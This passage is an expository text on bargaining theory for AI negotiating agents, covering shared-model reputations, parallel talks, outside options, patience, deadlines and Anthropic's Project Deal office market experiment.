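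The one-offer game from the discussion of hidden mandates shows why. A buyer in that game offers 420 dollars instead of 480 only if he thinks the agent is at least 25% likely to accept. Suppose buyers initially believe there is a 5% chance that the agent is obstinate, meaning that it always refuses 420. Each buyer can see what happened to earlier buyers.

1. If a buyer offers 420 and the agent refuses, something has happened that he thought at most 75% likely.
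2. An obstinate agent was certain to refuse, so the probability that the agent is obstinate rises by a factor of at least 1/0.75, or 4/3.
3. Ten such refusals raise it from 5% to at least 89%, which is above the 75% at which buyers prefer to offer 480.

So at most ten buyers will ever make the low offer of 420 dollars, whatever they think an ordinary agent would do. An agent that always refuses it loses at most ten sales and gains 80 dollars on each of the others.

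| Number of sales | Total gain if the agent always accepts 420 | Smallest total gain if it always refuses 420 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 dollars | 0 |
| 10 | 200 dollars | 0 |
| 14 | 280 dollars | 320 dollars |
| 100 | 2,000 dollars | 7,200 dollars |
| 10,000 | 200,000 dollars | 799,200 dollars |

The middle column assumes that buyers keep offering 420 once they know the agent accepts it. When there are few sales, the third column may understate the gain, because some buyers might offer 480 from the start.

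The advantage depends on facing buyers who don't return. A buyer who makes one purchase won't benefit from teaching the agent to back down, though later buyers would. A firm that buys thousands of pianos through its own agent can benefit on later purchases, so both sides then have a reputation to build. Klaus Schmidt's 1993 study of repeated games, as Abreu and Gul describe it, found that one party can still get its commitment payoff when both can build reputations, provided that their interests conflict in a particular way, that party is patient enough, and its opponent is very probably ordinary. Similarly, in Abreu and Gul's model of a single negotiation, if one side becomes vastly more patient than the other, an ordinary opponent gives in to the more patient side's greediest possible demand.

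### Thousands of agents, one model

A person who sells one piano in her life can't build a reputation for refusing low offers. But if her agent runs on the same language model as thousands of others, buyers may judge it by what the others did. If those agents have refused $420 for months, buyers may offer her $480.

A model's reputation for refusing to concede helps a seller only as far as the model's past behaviour predicts what her agent will do. Her agent also follows her instructions, which differ from other sellers'. The buyer can therefore learn from a shared record what proportion of agents on this model refuse 420, and he offers 480 only while that share is above 75%.

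No individual seller has a reason to maintain the agents' reputation for firmness, because a firm agent whose instructions are hidden never earns her more than a flexible one. If enough sellers choose flexible agents, the share of firm agents falls below 75% and the price drops for every seller. A dealer who owned all the pianos would take this loss into account, unlike sellers who each own one. The company that supplies the agents could prevent the drop by setting their limits itself, though its customers might not want an agent that could lose them their only sale.

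A shared model is also easier to test. A buyer who meets a human seller has one chance to find out whether she will give way, but anyone with access to the model can rehearse the negotiation as often as he likes. Suppose an agent gives in under pressure in 1% of talks. After one trial, a buyer will probably conclude that it is obstinate, but over 500 trials he has a 99.3% chance of seeing it give in at least once. The trials are most useful when the weakness is in the model itself, because a tester can't reproduce a weakness in the seller's instructions without knowing them.

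An agent that bluffs by imitating an obstinate type gains from the other side's uncertainty, and a thousand rehearsals can remove most of it. Testing helps an agent with a fixed floor, because it passes every trial and the buyers who ran them have good reason to offer 480. An agent that holds firm for 20 rounds and then accepts a fallback price falls between these cases. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a similar problem in a 2011 paper by Wolitzky, where some parties claim to be committed and hold out for a long time before giving in. If such parties outnumber the truly committed, the other side does best to wait. Twenty rounds take a buyer's agent a few minutes, so once a test reveals the pattern, the first 19 refusals gain the agent nothing.

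Once one buyer finds a weakness, every deployment is exposed to it. Suppose an argument reliably gets a model to lower its price from 480 dollars to 420. A human salesman who falls for it loses his employer money on a few sales before someone notices. If the argument circulates online and 10,000 sellers use the model, they could lose a total of 600,000 dollars on one piano each. They would also lose the reputation that had protected them, because buyers who had been offering 480 would now try the argument first.

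There is little evidence that a model's name predicts how it bargains. Liang and Xu found large differences between developers' models, but the differences depended on the opponent, so a model's record in one kind of negotiation may be misleading in another. They did not test whether a model gets better terms when the other side knows its name and record.

Such records also go out of date when a developer replaces a model, because buyers have less reason to expect the new model to behave like the old one. The agents may then have to earn the reputation again. In the one-offer game, they would lose at most ten sales in doing so, or 200 dollars in gains. That is trivial across 10,000 sellers, but the loss falls entirely on the sellers whose pianos went unsold.

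## Copies, parallel negotiations and outside options

A seller whose neighbour has already offered her 430 dollars can credibly refuse 420, even without a reputation for doing so. One principal can send copies of an AI agent to bargain with many people at once, which makes such alternatives easier to find, though they don't always lead to a better price.

### When an alternative changes the price

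Suppose the piano seller and the buyer are equally patient and exchange offers quickly, so each would get about 50 dollars of the surplus. The neighbour's offer of 430 would give the seller a gain of 30. She could threaten to leave unless the buyer pays 470, but he knows she would rather keep haggling for a gain of 50 than leave with 30, so the price stays at about 450.

If the neighbour offers 460, the seller can gain 60 by leaving, so the buyer has to match that offer. He has no reason to go higher, and he keeps 40. If the seller makes the offer instead and the buyer's discount factor is 0.99, he accepts 39.60 and she gets 60.40. Her gain approaches 60 as the rounds get shorter. Economists call this the outside option principle. An alternative matters only if it is worth more than its holder would get by bargaining without it, and in that case the holder gets only its value.

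The dealer who took the piano after the talks collapsed raised her gain because the talks could collapse against her will. Here only she can decide to leave, and nobody expects her to leave for 30 when she can get 50 by staying.

Many economists had nevertheless treated every outside option as the disagreement point in Nash's solution. The two methods give quite different results in the piano sale:

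| Seller's gain if she leaves | Her gain if it is the disagreement point | Her gain under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 50 dollars | 50 dollars |
| 30 dollars | 65 dollars | 50 dollars |
| 60 dollars | 80 dollars | 60 dollars |
| 80 dollars | 90 dollars | 80 dollars |

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle against the conventional method in the laboratory and found that the principle performed well.

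Later experiments were less favourable to the theory. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discount factors, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first in one experiment. The results largely contradicted the theory's predictions, and players often wasted part of the surplus. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to differ more between games where the theory predicted larger differences.

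People also seem to underuse good alternatives when they bargain. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had players earn the amounts they would receive if they failed to agree. In about a quarter of cases, one player's amount was more than half the sum at stake, so an even split would have left that player worse off than no deal. Players still responded less to these amounts than theory predicts. An agent that leaves whenever its alternative is better would use that alternative more fully, but it may lose sales to people who keep offering an even split.

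An outside option can hurt its holder. In Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, a buyer who places a low value on the good can show this by answering slowly. The buyer has less room to delay if the seller can break off the talks and sell on the open market. Buyers who value the good highly then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller earns less than she would without the option.

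### When the other buyer is bargaining too

So far the neighbour's offer has been fixed. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) study a seller who has to bargain with both buyers. In each round she picks one buyer, and chance decides whether she or that buyer makes the offer. All three are equally patient. In the piano sale, the buyer would pay up to 500 dollars and the neighbour up to 460.

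If all three players are patient and nobody's behaviour depends on earlier refusals, the buyer gets the piano for about 460 dollars. If behaviour can depend on earlier refusals, the seller's gain can be anything from 50 to 100 dollars, even in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The low prices arise when the seller almost always goes back to the buyer who has just turned her down. A buyer who expects this isn't afraid that refusing will lose him the piano. A selling agent that had to finish one conversation before starting another could fall into this pattern even with two buyers. The high prices arise when the buyer expects that, if he refuses, the seller will begin a long and fruitless negotiation with the neighbour, so he pays more to avoid the delay.

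The price returns to 460 if a failed talk does not sharply raise a buyer's relative chance of getting the piano and the seller does not approach a buyer hoping that the talk will fail. If chance, rather than the seller, decides whom she meets, her lowest expected gain is between 55 and about 58 dollars. A rule that spreads her attention between the buyers therefore protects most of the value of her alternative.

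### Many talks at once

An agent can run several talks at the same time and keep the best offer as its alternative. Suppose each buyer makes one offer, and the seller's gain from it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. The chance that all n offers fall below x is (x/100)ⁿ, so the expected best offer is

100 − 100/(n + 1) = 100n/(n + 1)

That is $50 with one negotiation, $80 with four and $90 with nine. Each new negotiation adds less than the one before, so the second adds $16.70 and the tenth adds 90 cents.

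Now suppose the agent is also bargaining with the buyer who would pay 500 dollars, and that it would get 50 dollars from him if it had no alternative. By the outside option principle, it gets the larger of 50 dollars and its best other offer.

| Other talks | Average best offer from them | Average gain from the 500-dollar buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50.00 dollars |
| 1 | 50.00 dollars | 62.50 dollars |
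| 4 | 80.00 dollars | 80.60 dollars |
| 9 | 90.00 dollars | 90.00 dollars |

The first extra talk raises the gain by 12.50 dollars on average, because half the time it brings an offer above 50, and those offers average 75. An offer of exactly 50 would change nothing.

A human seller can talk to several buyers, but each talk takes time. If each one costs her 5 dollars, the fourth raises her average best offer by just enough to cover its cost. With four talks, her best offer averages 80 dollars, and she keeps 60 after costs. An agent that pays 5 cents a talk can profitably open 44. Its best offer averages 97.80 dollars, and it keeps about 95.60.

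These gains depend on three conditions:

- The offers have to stay open until the agent has seen them all. If each of four offers has an even chance of lapsing first, the expected best one falls from 80 dollars to 61.25. An agent also has to wait for them. One that takes the first offer, as the shopping models tested by Bansal and colleagues usually did, averages 50 dollars however many talks it opens.
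- The buyers must not be doing the same. Suppose the seller can get a gain of 60 elsewhere and the buyer has found another piano that would give him 30. They still trade at 460, and he keeps 40. If the other piano would give him 45, they can't agree on any price. When both sides search widely, the price depends mostly on how many pianos and buyers there are.
- The deals must be substitutes, so that one replaces another. A seller with one piano can play buyers off against each other. A dealer with nine pianos and nine buyers would sell to all of them anyway, so leaving one for another gains her nothing. A builder who needs two adjoining plots is worse placed still, because neither owner's offer replaces the other's.

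### How many talks to open

Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, ask how many talks a buyer should start and how much it should be willing to pay in each. In their model, a platform has already accepted a customer's order and must buy the item from one of several sellers. It has time for only one round of talks, so it must start them all at once, and it gives every copy of its agent the same price cap.

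Scaled up to dollars, one of their examples has 20 sellers whose lowest acceptable prices average 100 and range evenly from 48 to 152. The order is worth 140 to the platform, and failing to fill it costs 20. Each talk costs 1 dollar, and each seller who accepts after the first costs 5, because the platform has to withdraw from the extra agreement. If the platform opens m talks with a cap of b dollars, and each seller accepts with probability q, the chance of at least one acceptance is S = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. Its expected profit is

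(140 − b)S − 20(1 − S) − m − 5(mq − S)

With a single negotiation, the platform does best with a price cap of about $104. The seller accepts 54% of the time, and the expected profit is about $9. The platform does best overall by opening 13 negotiations with a cap of $64.80. Each seller then accepts only 16% of the time, but the platform fills the order 90% of the time and its expected profit rises to $46.50. Each copy can bargain harder because the order no longer depends on any one negotiation.

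A fourteenth talk would matter only if the other 13 failed, which happens 10% of the time. Adding it at the same cap would lose the platform about 16 cents on average. Xu and Zhu prove that, for a given chance of acceptance, each extra talk is worth less than the one before, and that under certain conditions a buyer with more talks should set a lower cap. Across 1,944 simulated markets, a platform that always opened one talk got 61% of the best plan's gain over cancelling the order. A platform that either contacted every seller or cancelled the order got 86%.

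The benefit of parallel talks shrinks when sellers tend to refuse together. In a similar market with 20 sellers, Xu and Zhu found that a strong correlation between sellers' lowest prices cut the platform's profit from $51.90 to $4.20 if the platform ignored the correlation. A platform that accounted for it opened four talks instead of 14 and made $16.90. Sellers whose agents run on the same model might well respond alike, so a buyer could hold many talks and learn little more than it would from one.

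These simulations did not use language models as bargainers, and the sellers did not react to being one of many. The advantage of negotiating in parallel also depends on the deadline. If a platform could retry failed talks immediately at almost no cost, contacting sellers one at a time would do at least as well.

A buyer can also rehearse against a copy of the model behind the seller's agent and record which prices it accepts. This data could be valuable. In simulations by Xu and Zhu, a platform that had observed the lowest prices of 25 sellers earned about $6.90 less per order than one with perfect knowledge, while one that had observed 1,000 earned only 33 cents less. A rehearsal can't reveal this seller's lowest price, but the buyer might discover that the model usually gives up half of the remaining gap after each refusal, and plan his offers around that. The seller can remove this weakness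 by having ordinary code choose the prices and using the model only to write the messages.

### Withdrawing, and talks that never close

In the 13-talk plan, an average of 2.1 sellers accept each order, and the platform buys from one. In about 64% of orders, at least two accept, so the platform has to turn down at least one seller who accepted.

Researchers studied this problem before language models could negotiate. *Parallelism or Concession?* cites work from 2004 onwards on coordinating tentative agreements and withdrawals, and a 2020 study that trained agents by trial and error to bargain with several parties at once. *New Mechanism for Multiagent Extensible Negotiations* (2014) sets out rules for agencies that buy from competing suppliers. Before talks begin, the participants agree when offers and answers become binding and what the penalty is for withdrawing after that. Each side may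 withdraw at least once without penalty at an earlier stage, so the rules favour neither.

A penalty for withdrawing makes offers firmer. Suppose the seller's agent has accepted 460 dollars for the piano, and new offers are equally likely to fall anywhere from 400 to 500. If withdrawing is free, the agent drops the first buyer for any offer above 460, which is 40% of new offers. With a penalty of 20 dollars, it needs an offer above 480, which is only 20% of them. The first buyer can therefore rely more on the agent's acceptance, and he receives 20 dollars if it withdraws, provided that the penalty goes to him. The seller, however, gives up new offers between 460 and 480 dollars.

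Penalties don't compensate sellers whose talks never reach an agreement. If every platform opened 13 talks and filled 90% of its orders, sellers would take part in more than 14 talks for each sale. A human seller who spends 5 dollars' worth of time on each talk would spend about 72 dollars' worth per sale, more than the platform's cap of 64.80 dollars. Sellers would then have good reason to ignore enquiries, ask for deposits or use agents of their own.

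Xu and Zhu warn that parallel agents can amplify spam and accidental commitments. They recommend limits on how often agents may contact a seller, and say a buyer should count the seller's attention as part of the cost of each talk. In the example, that raises the cost of each talk from 1 dollar to 6, and the formula's best plan changes to four talks with a cap of about 82 dollars. A buyer won't adopt that plan unless a rule or a fee makes it pay the extra cost.

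### When the copies are for sale

Copying weakens an agent that sells its own work. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 dollars to have a manual translated, and the computing costs almost nothing. If only one agent can do the job and both sides are equally patient, they split the 100 dollars evenly. If two operators run copies of that agent, the buyer can turn to the second when the first asks for 50. Each copy would do better to ask for a little less than to lose the job, so the price falls towards the cost of computing.

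Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky analysed the reverse case in 1990, with one seller and two buyers who value the good equally. Abreu and Manea report Rubinstein and Wolinsky's result for patient parties. If the seller meets buyers at random, she gets the whole surplus in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. If she chooses which buyer to meet, she may get anything from half to all of it. The buyer of the translation is in the seller's position, and the copies are in the position of the two buyers.

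A human translator is usually better protected than an AI agent, because nobody can duplicate her when demand rises. Copies of an AI model are scarce only when computing capacity is short or someone restricts access to it.

The operators would avoid this loss if they bargained together. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, studied a firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers. Before bargaining, the groups choose to organise jointly if they are substitutes in production and separately if they are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful.

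A simplified calculation, which is not their model, shows why. Suppose the firm earns 100 dollars with both groups at work. A joint union splits this evenly with the firm. If the groups bargain separately, each splits evenly with the firm the profit that its own agreement adds, given what the other group is paid.

| Firm's earnings with one group alone | Total pay if the groups bargain separately | Total pay if they bargain jointly |
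|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars | 0 dollars | 50 dollars |
| 90 dollars | 10 dollars | 50 dollars |
| 50 dollars | 50 dollars | 50 dollars |
| 0 dollars | 66.70 dollars | 50 dollars |

In the second row, the firm earns 90 dollars with one group, so an agreement with the other adds only 10, and each group gets 5. In the last row, either group can stop all production, so the firm and the two groups each get a third. Copies that can each do the whole job belong in the first row, where separate bargaining costs them the most.

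Copies act as one seller when a single owner receives the money from all of them and sets the price. A developer that rents out its own model is in this position, although a rival's model of similar quality still gives the buyer an alternative. Identical copies have different interests when they work for different operators. Those operators could agree on a minimum price, but each would gain by secretly undercutting it, and competition law generally forbids such agreements.

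Identical agents might also keep prices up without an agreement. A copy could reason that the others will reach the same conclusion it does, so if it cuts its price, they will too, and none will gain. This reasoning is weak if operators give their copies different instructions, or if the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

The markets run by Struski and colleagues, in which every trader used the same model, don't settle whether copies act as one. The competitive price was 2 dollars. Average prices fell from 2.33 to 2.13 over five rounds among GPT-5.4 mini agents, stayed between 2.18 and 2.26 after the first round among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and ranged from 1.82 to 2.13 among GPT-5.4 agents. Since the buyers were copies too, a price above 2 dollars doesn't show that the sellers were acting as one. Struski and colleagues also point out that other studies often treat high prices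 and tiny price cuts as signs of collusion, even though the agents may have failed to find the competitive price.

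## Bargaining when neither side minds waiting

The seller and the buyer may also use copies of the same agent. Neither copy gets tired, and a round costs each a few cents at most. If their principals are in no hurry either, the two sides are under little pressure to agree. The theory's prediction then depends on whether waiting costs each side a tiny amount, nothing, or something less than a cent.

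### A tiny cost

When offers come quickly, the split depends only on the ratio of the two discount rates. Suppose the piano seller's rate is 1 a year and the buyer's is 2, so a year's wait reduces the value of money by about 63% for her and 86% for him. She gets 66.67 dollars of the 100. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002 she still gets 66.67 dollars, although a year's delay now costs each of them only about 7 cents.

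The prediction therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is hard to measure because both are close to zero. If we know only that each rate lies between 0.001 and 0.01, the seller could get anything from 9.10 to 90.90 dollars.

Two copies of an agent may also have exactly the same fixed cost per round. Suppose each round costs each side 5 cents in computing and delay has no other cost. Let x be the seller's gain when her agent proposes, and y her gain when the buyer's agent proposes.

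1. If her agent refuses an offer, it gets x next round but pays 5 cents, so the buyer's agent offers y = x − 0.05.
2. If the buyer's agent refuses, the seller gets y next round and the buyer pays 5 cents, so her agent can ask for x = y + 0.05.

These are the same equation, so they don't determine x. If the seller's agent makes the first offer, she can get anything from 5 cents to 100 dollars. Binmore and colleagues add that in some of these equilibria offers are refused, and the resulting delay need not become negligible as the rounds get shorter.

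### No cost at all

If neither side minds waiting, the seller's empty threat from the start of the alternating-offers game becomes a real one. She always demanded 80 dollars, but she could not credibly refuse 75, because 80 in the next round was worth only 72 to her. With a discount factor of 1, it is worth 80, so she refuses 75. The buyer gains nothing by refusing her demand, since he would get the same 20 dollars a round later. Neither side can do better by changing strategy at any point in the game, and the same is true if she always demands 30 or 99 dollars instead.

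In *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), players who are about to play a game first offer each other payments for choosing particular moves. Even with these more elaborate offers, some equilibria waste part of the available gain when time has no value. Allowing a player to opt out of the talks removes the equilibria with unreasonably high or low rewards, because a player who faces an unreasonable demand can leave.

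Some of these results disappear as soon as the players are even slightly impatient. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), the responder can't tell the first offer from the second. Delay can occur in this model if the players are perfectly patient, but the paper finds none for any discount factor below 1. In other models, delay is still possible when the players are slightly impatient. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties play a game against each other in every round without agreement, as a union and a firm might during a dispute. If the parties are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, some with delay, even though each side knows everything about the other.

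### Less than a cent

People pay in whole cents, and in a fast exchange a side can lose less than a cent by waiting another round. In *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) showed that any division can then be an equilibrium, even though both sides lose something by waiting.

Suppose the seller demands 80 dollars, offers come every minute, and both sides discount at 10% a year. If the buyer offers 79.99, she can refuse and collect 80 dollars a minute later, gaining a cent at a cost of less than a five-hundredth of a cent. When prices must be in whole cents, the buyer can't offer anything closer to 80. In Rubinstein's game, which allows fractions of a cent, he could offer an amount so close to 80 that refusing would cost her more than she gained, so she couldn't hold out for the full 80.

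Any division is possible as long as one round's delay on the entire surplus costs less than a cent. At 10% a year, the limits are:

| Time between offers | Largest surplus for which any division is possible |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 36.50 dollars |
| 1 hour | 876 dollars |
| 1 minute | about 52,600 dollars |
| 1 second | about 3.2 million dollars |

For the piano's 100 dollars, the offers only have to come less than about nine hours apart.

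The deal can also come after any number of refusals. Suppose both sides expect to split the money evenly in the thousandth round. Until then, whoever proposes demands everything and the other side refuses. If the seller offers an even split in the third round, the buyer concludes that she will now give up all 100 dollars, so he refuses and holds out for that. She foresees this, so she doesn't make the offer.

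The prediction is more precise for larger sums, but only as a share of the sum. The opener's best and worst equilibrium results can differ by at most a cent divided by the fraction of value lost per round. With offers every minute, that limit is about 52,600 dollars, or half a percent of a 10-million-dollar surplus. With offers every second, it is nearly a third of the surplus, so faster agents make the outcome harder to predict.

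In their survey, Binmore and colleagues thought the answer to this objection depends on whether bargainers distinguish finer steps in the cost of delay or in money. They judged that people usually distinguish finer steps in money, in which case Rubinstein's result remains useful. The opposite seems likely for two programs, which can calculate a loss of a thousandth of a cent while the payment system accepts only whole cents. By the survey's test, the programs' bargain would then have no definite outcome.

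Van Damme and colleagues argue that the cost of a minute's delay and the size of a cent both have little influence, so a model should include both or neither. They also doubt that real bargainers would respond to either. That seems right for an afternoon's talks about a piano, and a forecast of 66.67 dollars that depends on 7 cents a year is not credible. The formula is more believable when a round costs enough to notice, as when a firm loses 1,370 dollars a day on a delayed contract.

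Agents can also stop bargaining even when delay doesn't reduce their payoffs. Liang and Xu's agents stopped after about four rounds when the prompts left out discounting.

### Patience and longer disputes

Two patient parties may still waste much of the surplus if each pretends it will never give in. In the earlier war of attrition, where two equally patient parties each demanded 70 of the 100 dollars, delay cost them 40 dollars. When both mind waiting less, a smaller chance that the other will concede is enough to keep each holding out, so both concede more slowly.

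| Each side's loss from waiting | Half the talks last longer than | Average loss to the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a week | 23 weeks | 40 dollars |
| 1% a week | 46 weeks | 40 dollars |
| 10% a year | 4.6 years | 40 dollars |

Halving the discount rates doubles how long the talks take but leaves the loss at 40% of the surplus. The loss depends on how much each side demands. If each asks for 60 dollars instead of 70, the average loss falls to 20 dollars, and with a discount rate of 2% a week, half the talks end within nine weeks.

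The extra delay harms other people. Suppose two firms are arguing over the price of a part, and a hospital loses 1,000 dollars every week without it. If the firms discount the future at 2% a week, the dispute lasts 33 weeks on average, and at 1% it lasts 67. The firms lose the same 40% either way, while the hospital's average loss rises from about 33,000 to 67,000 dollars.

The principals can suffer in the same way if their agents are more patient than they are. If both agents act as though a week's wait cost 0.1% when it costs each principal 2%, the average dispute lasts almost 13 years, and the two principals together keep about 7 of the 100 dollars. A principal would presumably step in long before that to limit her own losses, but she has to notice the delay first, and the principal who notices first and hurries to settle will probably get the worse terms.

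### Round limits and random endings

A marketplace could limit the number of rounds, as most experiments with language models do. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, talks that reach the limit end in disagreement. Its rules also forbid buyers from lowering their offers and sellers from raising theirs, but an agent can obey these rules by repeating the same price forever, so the limit is still necessary.

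In theory, a known limit on how long talks can last gives nearly everything to whoever proposes last. Suppose the seller's agent has the final offer. It can ask for all but a cent in the last round, and waiting a minute costs it less than a cent, so it refuses anything less in the round before. The same reasoning applies in every earlier round. Van Damme and colleagues show that with whole cents and fast offers this holds however distant the limit is. If money were perfectly divisible, the advantage would eventually fade as the limit moved further away, but only slowly. With an offer every minute and interest at 10% a year, the side with the last offer would still get about 68% if the talks could run for ten years. A marketplace could remove the advantage by drawing lots for the last offer, because each side would then expect 50 dollars from waiting and refuse anything less.

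Practical experience with round limits is mixed. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), buying and selling agents haggled over cars, electronic devices and real estate for at most 30 rounds. Some buyers kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the limit stopped them. This happened mostly with weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, and with low budgets. Some of those budgets were below the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed and the limit saved only computing. Buyers with generous budgets tended instead to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with tight budgets. Accepting any affordable price ends the talks quickly but favours the seller.

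If the talks end at random, neither side can exploit a last round. Suppose the marketplace closes the talks with a 1% chance after each refusal. That risk is worth up to a dollar of the piano's surplus, far more than a cent, so the opener's possible results now lie within a dollar of each other, close to an even split. Differences in patience then hardly matter. With discount rates of 0.001 and 0.002 a year, the less patient buyer gets almost half instead of a third. The economist Eric Rasmusen also finds an even split in a model where each side chooses how tough to be. Being tougher raises both a side's share and the risk of a breakdown, and the side with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it has more to lose. If toughness causes delay instead of breakdown, the split is still even, but the two sides waste some time.

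Agents that refuse three offers before agreeing would lose about 3% of their deals under this random-ending rule. The rule also favours the less risk-averse side.

### Deadlines and computing budgets

A deadline that only one side knows is harsher. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses automated negotiators that each have a firm, private deadline and may make offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, and the agent with that deadline then concedes the whole surplus. An offer to share the surplus would suggest that its sender is short of time, so the recipient would do better to wait. If the seller must sell by Friday and the buyer can wait until Sunday, the buyer gets the piano on Friday for 400 dollars. In most cases neither side's discount factor nor its attitude to risk changes the result.

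A computing budget works like a private deadline if the agent keeps spending, and this favours the operator who can pay for more rounds. But an agent that stays silent spends almost nothing, so a budget alone can't end talks in which each side is waiting for the other to write.

Language models often fail to act on a deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer, including salary and vacation days, within four, five or six minutes. Each message used as much time as a person would take to say it. When two copies of the GPT-5.1 version then used in ChatGPT were told only the total time at the start, 4% of pairs reached a deal. When each message came with the remaining time, 32% did. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents that saw the remaining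 time were far more likely to accept them.

The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of cases when the limit was five to nine messages instead of minutes, so it could negotiate this contract. Other models varied widely:

| Model | Deals when told the limit once | Deals when told the remaining time at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
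| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% |

Qwen3-8B with reasoning generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens before each message, so it ran out of time after a few turns. Claude's figures are too low to tell whether it misjudged the time or couldn't solve this negotiation.

A vague warning at every turn that the deadline was approaching worked better for GPT-5.1 than an exact countdown. Telling the agents to estimate the time themselves raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. Sehgal and colleagues did not test people under the same conditions. They also always gave both agents the same information, so we don't know which side would gain if only one knew how much time was left.

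### Splitting the difference

Two parties with no reason to hurry could also agree because they both see one division as obvious. An even split favours whoever would have done worse under the formula, usually the side in more of a hurry, but it requires both sides to know roughly what they are dividing.

Language models don't reliably share that convention. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in the sale of a house, where the seller would accept as little as 225,000 dollars and the buyer would pay up to 235,000. Human pairs typically settled at the midpoint, 230,000. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at 225,000, which gave the buyer the whole 10,000-dollar gain, and several models revealed the seller's lowest price early. The agents had no trouble ending their talks, which took only five or six turns.

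Shah and colleagues also gave both sides good alternatives and little time pressure. When the agents had details of the house, the median price was $225,000 for two models, $230,000 for another and $233,800 for the fourth. The same models' prices were similarly scattered when both sides were in a weak position and pressed for time, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than how much either side minded waiting. The spread is consistent with the theory that any division is possible when neither side minds waiting, but it is not strong evidence for it.

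Agents' instructions can determine whether they settle on a convention. *Sharing the Road* (2026) describes two agents that negotiate how automated and human-driven vehicles should share a road. In one example, both were told to be fair, and their combined claims fell from 110% of what was available in the first round to 105% in the second and 100% in the third. In another, both were told to be aggressive, and they stayed deadlocked although each kept adjusting its claim. Each result comes from a single example. A fair agent that meets an aggressive one may end up making all the concessions.

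Negotiating programs can also follow a rule of conceding only when the others do. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) shows how three such programs can get stuck. Each makes a new offer only if none of the others has made fewer offers than it has. Suppose the second program has fallen one offer behind. It accepts an old proposal from the first, the third rejects that proposal, and the first and third wait for the second to offer something new. Because acceptances don't count as concessions, the second never catches up and the same exchange repeats. Counting an accepted proposal as an offer lets the second program catch up, so the others make new offers again.

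## Whether designers can choose an agent's bargaining traits

In the road-sharing example, agents told to be fair reached a deal in three rounds, while agents told to be aggressive stayed deadlocked. Larger tests suggest that instructions reliably change how an agent talks and sometimes change which deals it accepts. Their effect on what the principal gets is less certain, so a principal may not be able to give her agent any trait she wants just by asking for it.

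### Two markets for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market that the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. The company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent and gave each person 100 dollars to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel without consulting anyone.

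Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus versions counted, and the employees learned which one after they filled in a survey. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

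In the mixed versions, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus sold it and 38 when Haiku did. The stronger model also got better prices across the whole market, while a request for aggressive bargaining had no clear effect:

| Outcome | Opus agent instead of Haiku | Principal asked for aggressive bargaining |
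|---|---|---|
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher, not quite statistically significant | 5.2 points, which chance could easily explain |
| Price received as seller | 2.68 dollars more | About 1 dollar more after allowing for the asking price, not significant |
| Price paid as buyer | 2.45 dollars less | 0.56 dollars more, not significant |

The gains from the better model were substantial relative to the median price of 12 dollars. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may overstate the effect if Opus agents also found better opportunities.

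The evidence about style is weaker because people chose their own style, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. The difference may therefore be due to the asking prices in the instructions rather than the aggressive style, though aggressive sellers may simply have owned more expensive things.

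People hardly noticed which model they had. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could explain. A principal therefore can't rely on her own impression of her agent's deals to judge whether it bargains well.

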